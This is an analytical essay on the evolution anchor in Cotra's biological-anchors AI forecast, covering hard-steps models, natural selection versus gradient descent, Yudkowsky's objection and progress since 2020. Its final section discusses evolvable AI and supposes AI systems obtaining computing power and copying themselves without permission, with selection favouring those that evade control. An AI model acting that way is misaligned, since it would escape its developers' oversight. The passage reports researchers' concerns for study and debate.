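Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson estimates about six hard steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve. They summarise Erdil's adjustment as zero to six orders of magnitude, which gives an anchor of 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. Three hard steps correspond to slightly more than six orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt caution that these numbers depend heavily on Hanson's model.

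The formula also assumes that the steps are about equally hard. Suppose there are two steps and the combined chance is 10^-20. If each step has a chance of 10^-10 within the habitable period, a run 10^10 times as long makes both likely. If one has a chance of 10^-2 and the other 10^-18, the run must be about 10^18 times as long. But the adjustment could be too large if some hard steps came before neurons, as the origin of life must have. Waiting for those steps adds nothing to a total that counts only neurons, and a developer can skip them.

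Erdil argues for no adjustment at all because the abilities relevant to general intelligence may have appeared only in the last ten million years, after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split from those of gorillas. In Hanson's model, hard steps are about 300 million years apart on average. If a hard step became possible ten million years ago, with 1.1 billion years still to go, it would be about equally likely to happen at any time in that period on planets where it happened at all. It would have about a 1% chance of happening in the first ten million years, so the change from apes to humans was probably not a hard step.

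But this shows only that humans were not especially lucky once apes existed. A rerun starting from the first neurons would also have to produce something like an ape. Convergent evolution makes that earlier stage seem less of an obstacle, since crows and octopuses became fairly intelligent separately. Early nervous systems may still have been unusual in a way that let brains grow more capable, and Shulman notes that this could have been a hard step that left no visible trace.

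We can't detect every kind of luck from the timing of evolutionary events either. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that few early designs can lead to human-level intelligence. Whichever design comes first fills the available niches and prevents better ones from evolving. Most planets then never produce human-level intelligence, and the timing looks normal on those that do. A developer simulating evolution would have to start again, perhaps many times, because running a failed simulation for longer wouldn't help.

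### Waiting for the environment

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose an explanation of the delays that involves no hard steps. For much of its history, the Earth's surface was unsuitable for humans and for some of their necessary predecessors. Animals need oxygen, for example, and microbes took billions of years to produce an atmosphere with enough of it. Mills and colleagues suggest that the environment became suitable in stages and that humans evolved "on time", meaning relatively quickly once conditions were right.

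If they are right, Carter was wrong to treat the speed of evolution as unrelated to the planet's history. A long delay can be due to slow changes in the oceans and atmosphere rather than the wait for an improbable mutation. The team also questions whether transitions that seem to have happened only once really did. Other lineages may have made the same change and died out without leaving evidence, or the first to make it may have taken over the habitat and left no opportunity for a second.

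Their proposal is a possible alternative, but it doesn't show that every transition was likely. Mills himself says in Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets* that hard steps "may not actually exist". Even if animals needed oxygen, the evolution of brains could still have depended on chance. Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist* reports that, on this view, another intelligent species could readily emerge if humans went extinct. That prediction goes beyond the evidence from crows and octopuses.

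The remaining life of the biosphere is also uncertain. Cowing (2025), in *A Reassessment Of The “hard-steps” Model For The Evolution Of Intelligent Life*, reprints the team's estimate of 0.5 to 1.5 billion years. With 4.4 billion years already past, the even-spacing rule gives about nine hard steps if 0.5 billion years remain and about three if 1.5 billion remain.

Environmental windows would make the repeatability premise of Cotra's anchor more plausible but its count premise less plausible. A developer would need to give the simulated animals suitable conditions at the right times. Calculating the whole history of the oceans and atmosphere could take a lot of computation, but setting the oxygen level from known measurements would take almost none.

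### What the odds do to the limit

The table's middle column shows Cotra's total divided by the chance that one run succeeds, as Erdil first proposed. The figures assume that reruns are independent and that each lasts as long as the original.

| Chance that one run succeeds | Expected compute (FLOP) | Compute for a 90% chance of success (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 × 10^41 | 4 × 10^41 |
| 1 in 12 | 1.2 × 10^42 | 2.7 × 10^42 |
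| 1 in a million | 10^47 | 2.3 × 10^47 |
| 1 in 10^20 | 10^61 | 2.3 × 10^61 |
| 1 in 10^1000 | 10^1041 | 2.3 × 10^1041 |

The ordinary contingency that biologists observe in lab experiments and wild species would raise the limit by only an order of magnitude or two, which is less than the existing uncertainty in Cotra's total. The limit fails only if human intelligence was extraordinarily unlikely to evolve. No experiment shows that it was, but the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't rule this out unless one accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA).

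Biologists and neuroscientists can study the parts of the problem that involve convergence and timing. They could find out whether neurons evolved more than once and whether crow, octopus and human brains solve problems in similar ways. Fossils could show that a supposedly unique transition happened several times, and scientists could use better records of ancient oxygen to test whether animals appeared soon after conditions allowed. The argument from convergence would be stronger if the same method of learning had evolved independently in different lineages, and weaker if octopus brains lacked some simple feature that makes human brains easy to extend.

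Such findings can't decide between SSA and SIA. Shulman and Bostrom leave that dispute to philosophers, physicists and mathematicians. The people who developed the hard-steps model have not always worked closely with biologists. Adam Frank, an astrophysicist who worked with Mills, writes in Big Think that the model had been unknown to the two geobiologists on the team and to almost everyone outside the small community that studies intelligent life in the universe.

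## From natural selection to machine learning

The efficiency premise, that engineers' methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, requires little of those methods. Cotra describes the evolution anchor as the case in which human designers save very little compute compared with simulating natural selection from a primitive starting point, such as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. The premise would fail only if gradient descent and everything else engineers might try were less efficient than that simulation.

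### One generation and one training step

In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande worked out how selection changes a population's average traits in one generation. His equation closely resembles the rule for gradient descent:

change in average traits = *G* × slope of fitness

change in parameters = −(learning rate) × slope of error

The slope of fitness measures how much a small increase in each trait would raise the logarithm of mean fitness. *G* is a table of genetic variances and covariances. The variances measure how much heritable variation each trait has, and the covariances measure how much the same genes affect two traits. The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses.

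Suppose selection favours larger brains, with a slope of 0.05, and smaller bodies, with a slope of −0.10. If brain size has a genetic variance of 0.4 and a genetic covariance of 0.3 with body size, average brain size changes by 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.01. Brains shrink even though selection favours larger ones, because many of the genes that shrink bodies also shrink brains. In plain gradient descent, by contrast, the direction in which each parameter moves depends only on its own slope.

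The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank generalises the resemblance in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025). The Price equation divides any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Frank derives from it a form that natural selection, gradient descent and many other learning methods share:

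change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is the slope of fitness or performance. The metric determines how far a given force moves each trait or parameter, as *G* does in Lande's equation and the learning rate does in gradient descent. Bias includes momentum carried over from earlier steps, and noise includes chance effects such as the random choice of training examples.

Two methods that share an equation can still differ in efficiency, because the equation leaves out the computation needed to find the slope. Developers find the slope by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to every parameter and takes about twice as much computation as running the model. If they changed one parameter at a time instead, they would have to rerun GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, 175 billion times to find the slope for all its parameters. Natural selection has no such shortcut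 and responds to the slope only through births and deaths, which also depend heavily on luck.

In practice the advantage of gradient descent can be much smaller. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained neural networks to play Atari video games with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network's parameters and moves towards the changes that score well. On most games it matched the final score of a standard gradient method with only 3 to 10 times as much play. It is often unclear from a game's score which action earned the points, so the gradient method had a poor signal too.

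The table compares a generation of 100,000 small primates, each living ten years with a brain that runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, with an average GPT-3 training step.

| | One generation of selection | One step of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each variant is | Every parameter of one model |
| Signal | Number of offspring each animal leaves | Error on each example, traced back to every parameter |
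| Where new designs come from | Random mutation and sex | The slope |
| Most information gained | 1 bit by the older limits, about 600 by the newer one for an effective population of 10,000 | About 7 million bits |
| Computation | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^18 FLOP |

GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models of its type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give GPT-3 a capacity of about 6 × 10^11 bits. Its training therefore took at least 5 × 10^11 FLOP per bit stored. By the estimates given earlier, the evolution anchor comes to between 2 × 10^31 and 10^34 FLOP for each bit that selection added to the human lineage.

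This gap of about 20 orders of magnitude overstates the advantage of gradient descent. Many of GPT-3's bits store facts and phrases from its training text, while a bit in the genome may help specify how a brain learns.

Selection may also become better at searching over time. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that it can change the links between genes much as a simple neural network learns associations. If two traits are repeatedly useful together, selection strengthens the genetic links that make them develop together. A population can then produce useful combinations in new conditions. If they are right, engineers' methods have a smaller advantage over evolution than they would if evolution were trial and error that never improved.

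### Whether training resembles evolution or a lifetime

Selection changes genomes, and a genome is far too small to describe an adult brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated in 2019 that listing the connections among a human brain's 10^11 neurons would take about 4 × 10^15 bits, several hundred thousand times the genome's capacity. The genome can therefore contain only rules for building a brain.

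Zador describes two nested processes. Evolution adjusts the brain's wiring rules over many generations, and learning adjusts the brain within one life. He stresses how much evolution contributes. Spiders hunt without lessons, and a colt walks within hours of birth. An artificial network usually starts with random parameters, so in his view its training has to do the work of both evolution and learning.

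Pope instead compares AI training with learning during a lifetime. In his view, evolution mostly set up the brain's learning methods and drives. Brains then learned in vastly more steps than evolution took, but nearly everything they learned was lost when they died, except what people passed on through culture.

The disagreement between Zador and Pope affects what the anchor measures, although neither was disputing Cotra's total and Zador wrote before her draft appeared. Zador's view supports comparing a training run with evolution. If Pope is right, the closest biological equivalent of a training run is one person's learning over a lifetime, which Cotra estimates takes about 10^24 FLOP by age 32. Evolution would then correspond to researchers' search for better architectures and training methods.

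That research takes computation too. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development went to experiments and other work, not to the final training of the models it released. Even if all the experiments in the field have used 1,000 times as much computation as the largest training run for which Epoch published an estimate in 2025, the total would be about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, more than eleven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. That total covers only the search so far, because researchers haven't yet produced a transformative model.

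### AlphaStar and a fraction of a second

Cotra's most striking evidence for the efficiency premise is that AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, is far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, although its training took less computation than one second of evolution. She assumes here that humans' ancestors collectively performed 3 × 10^24 FLOP every second, slightly less than in her main estimate, so AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP equal about a thirtieth of a second. Her overall framework predicted that the models of 2020 would be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which seemed to her roughly right.

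Converting AlphaStar's compute, about 10^23 FLOP, into a fraction of a second of evolution makes selection look weaker than it is. The time is so short because the comparison divides the compute among all 10^21 animals alive at once, which leaves each with about 100 operations. Anyone trying to evolve a game-playing program on that budget would use far fewer animals. A nematode's neurons perform about 10^10 operations in a twelve-day life, so the budget would cover 10^13 lives, leaving out the computation for their surroundings. That is enough for a million worms to evolve for ten million generations, or about 330,000 years. Nobody knows how well their descendants would play StarCraft, but selection would have a serious chance to improve them over that many generations.

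AlphaStar also had help from people. Before it played against other versions of itself, DeepMind trained it to imitate human players using 971,000 recorded games. This stage alone made it better than 84% of ranked players.

Engineers don't always outdo nature, either. Cotra reports that Christiano, in a brief investigation, found that human technologies typically cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts and are one to three orders of magnitude less energy-efficient. She also estimates that AlphaStar needed 10,000 human lifetimes of experience. Both were among her reasons for centring the lifetime anchor about three orders of magnitude above the computation done by one human brain.

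Such comparisons count the resources needed to build, run or teach an organism that has already evolved. They leave out the long search that produced the organism's design, which is what the efficiency premise is about. An engineer's search could therefore use far less computation than evolution did, even if the resulting learner were much worse than a human child.

### What models inherit from people

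AlphaStar's recorded games illustrate a larger problem with using AI's successes as evidence. Language models learn from text that people wrote with evolved brains, in languages and sciences that took thousands of years to develop. The FLOP count for a training run includes none of that work. When such a model solves a physics problem, its success shows how well gradient descent can extract an ability from human writing, which is probably much easier than producing the ability from nothing.

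Cotra's figures allow a rough estimate of the missing computation. She equates the 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in GPT-3's training with about 10^11 seconds of human reading. If people wrote as fast as they read, their brains would have performed 10^11 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^26 FLOP while writing that text, about 300 times as much as GPT-3's training run. This is probably an underestimate, because people write more slowly than they read and spend years learning what to write.

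A generous estimate would include every human brain that ever existed. About 10^11 people have been born. If each had lived for 32 years, their brains would have performed 10^35 FLOP, which is a millionth of the evolution anchor. Adding human culture would therefore hardly change the upper limit. A developer also doesn't have to repeat this computation, because the text people wrote already exists.

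The inheritance matters more to the premise that gradient descent searches more efficiently than natural selection. Language models' progress would be strong evidence for this premise if they had to develop language and science for themselves, but it is weaker evidence because they inherit both from people. This inheritance could also affect developers if a transformative model needs abilities that people use but seldom write down, since the model would have little text from which to learn them.

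Some programs have learned without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing only against itself. But its programmers supplied the rules and a clear measure of success. Nobody has trained a system with the breadth of a language model without material that people wrote or recorded.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky made a broader objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 series of mostly imaginary conversations. In one, set around 2006, somebody on the internet adds up the operations performed by all brains before modern humans, gets about 10^43, and concludes that human-level AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky objects that evolution and AI developers use computation so differently that the amount evolution needed is no guide to how much developers will need.

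Yudkowsky makes the same point about energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The mistake is obvious because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, but he thinks that if they knew more, they would find comparing their computation just as useless.

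In his view, the arrival of AI depends on the growth of computing power, progress in understanding intelligence, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of understanding. Forecasters have a graph only for the growth of computing power.

Researchers' contribution is especially hard to measure in operations. At Cotra's rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the brains of 100,000 researchers would perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in ten years. That is negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP, but one good idea from them could reduce the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

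None of this implies that AI will need more computation than evolution used. Yudkowsky is confident that people who understood intelligence well could build a mind that uses less computation than a human brain, partly because a typical neuron can fire only about 200 times a second. Brains therefore have to do many things in parallel that a fast chip could do with fewer operations in sequence. He considers the biological totals far too large, so he objects mainly to using 10^41 as an estimate.

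His energy example does raise a problem for upper limits. Anyone who had treated 20 watts as the most a thinking machine could need would have badly mispredicted what engineers would do. The computers that train today's largest models draw more than 100 megawatts, over five million times as much. Nature's resource use is therefore an upper limit only where the efficiency premise holds.

*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes the one passage in which Yudkowsky directly answers the argument for an upper limit. He doubted that the architecture Cotra has in mind could reach human-level intelligence with any amount of compute. He expected the exact GPT architecture, if scaled up, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4.

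Karnofsky, who wrote the reply, agrees that the exact architecture might not be enough. But he thinks something fairly close to it would probably work, given enough computing power and decades of further innovation. He adds that Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on deep learning succeeding. By the time the method she describes is affordable, someone may have succeeded with it or with a cheaper one. The limit would still hold if the cheaper method were unlike evolution.

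### The record since 2020

Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*. By 2022, she had moved her central date to 2040. Most estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s by February 2026, when Astral Codex Ten revisited the forecast.

Astral Codex Ten draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023 as a successor to Cotra's. Both models projected that effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's figures. Each year, computation alone grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient.

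Cotra's largest error was about how fast algorithms would improve, the part of her model she had thought about least. Her main source found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She assumed that progress towards a transformative model would be slower. It has apparently been faster, because frontier AI has more room for improvement than an easy, well-studied task. With Epoch's growth rates, Davidson's model gives a central date of 2030 instead of 2043.

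The Astral Codex Ten review has little bearing on the evolution anchor. It misstates the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but the error doesn't affect its conclusions. The review finds that the forecast would barely change if it used only the anchor based on the human brain with a horizon of hours to days. Cotra's date was too late because she underestimated the growth of effective compute, so correcting it doesn't require changing her biological assumptions.

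Epoch's largest published estimate in 2025 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for training xAI's Grok 4. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger. But Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a 2025 run of that size was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The table compares this figure with her median estimates and shows how long it would take to close the remaining gaps at 10.7-fold growth a year.

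| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Median ÷ 2025 run | Years from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 0.1 | Already passed |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 100 | 2 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 300,000 | 5 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 10^9 | 9 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^12 | 12 |

The last rows are calculations, not forecasts. Reaching the evolution anchor in 12 years would take nearly five million times as much actual computation as Grok 4 and algorithms half a million times as efficient as those of 2025. Cotra's forecast capped the amount that better algorithms could reduce this anchor's requirement after 2020 at a factor of 100,000. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would pass that limit in 2031.

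AI systems have meanwhile become far more capable. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warned that its tasks can't measure longer times reliably. These times differ from the effective horizons in Cotra's anchors.

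The progress also bears on Yudkowsky's doubts about scaling. Models have gone well beyond GPT-4 without a complete break from deep learning, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the paradigm shift he expected had not happened by early 2026. But besides enlarging the GPT architecture, developers have trained models by reinforcement learning and let them reason for longer before answering, so his narrower prediction about scaling alone has not been tested separately.

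Cotra, who now works at METR, said in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her 14 January predictions about software engineering already felt "much too conservative" a month later. She was not revising the 2020 report, and she doesn't appear to have published a retrospective on the evolution anchor.

None of this tests the upper limit directly. Showing that the limit is too low would require evidence that no run of 10^41 FLOP could produce a transformative model, and a run that large is impossible at present. If someone trains a transformative model with 10^30 FLOP, the requirement will have been below the limit, as Cotra expected. But that wouldn't show that a rerun of evolution would succeed with 10^41 FLOP, because the model would have come from a different process and learned from human data.

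The progress does make a requirement above 10^41 somewhat less likely, because it is further evidence that gradient descent doesn't easily get stuck.

Forecasters also need a biological limit less than they did in 2020. The AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), originally used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Extrapolating from measured abilities has its own risks, but it doesn't require estimates of ancient animal populations, such as the number of nematodes in the Cambrian period.

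### AI systems that evolve

Evolutionary biologists have more direct expertise in what happens if AI systems themselves begin to evolve. *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026, is about AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Szathmáry wrote it with Luc Steels, who works on AI and robotics. They think such systems may soon emerge from existing trends.

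Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as fitness and control which systems reproduce. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and favors systems that are good at spreading, whether or not they are useful to people.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, already does a limited kind of breeding. Language models suggest changes to a computer program, automated tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. These changes are informed suggestions rather than random mutations, and they come from models that have already learned from human text. The evolution of such systems therefore has little to do with the 10^41 operations that natural evolution may have taken to get from the first neurons to humans.

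The biologists are concerned about control. HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, quotes Müller as saying that "evolving AI systems will be particularly hard to control". Evolution tends to produce selfish actors, and an AI system wouldn't need superior intelligence to become one, just as bacteria need no intelligence to evolve resistance to antibiotics.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputed the threat from evolvable AI in a PNAS reply in July 2026, according to *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, published by Prior Probability. The reply's title, *Domesticated, not feral*, compares AI with animals whose breeding people control. The comparison holds only if developers continue to decide which systems get copied. If AI systems could obtain computing power and copy themselves without permission, selection could begin to favour those that evade control.
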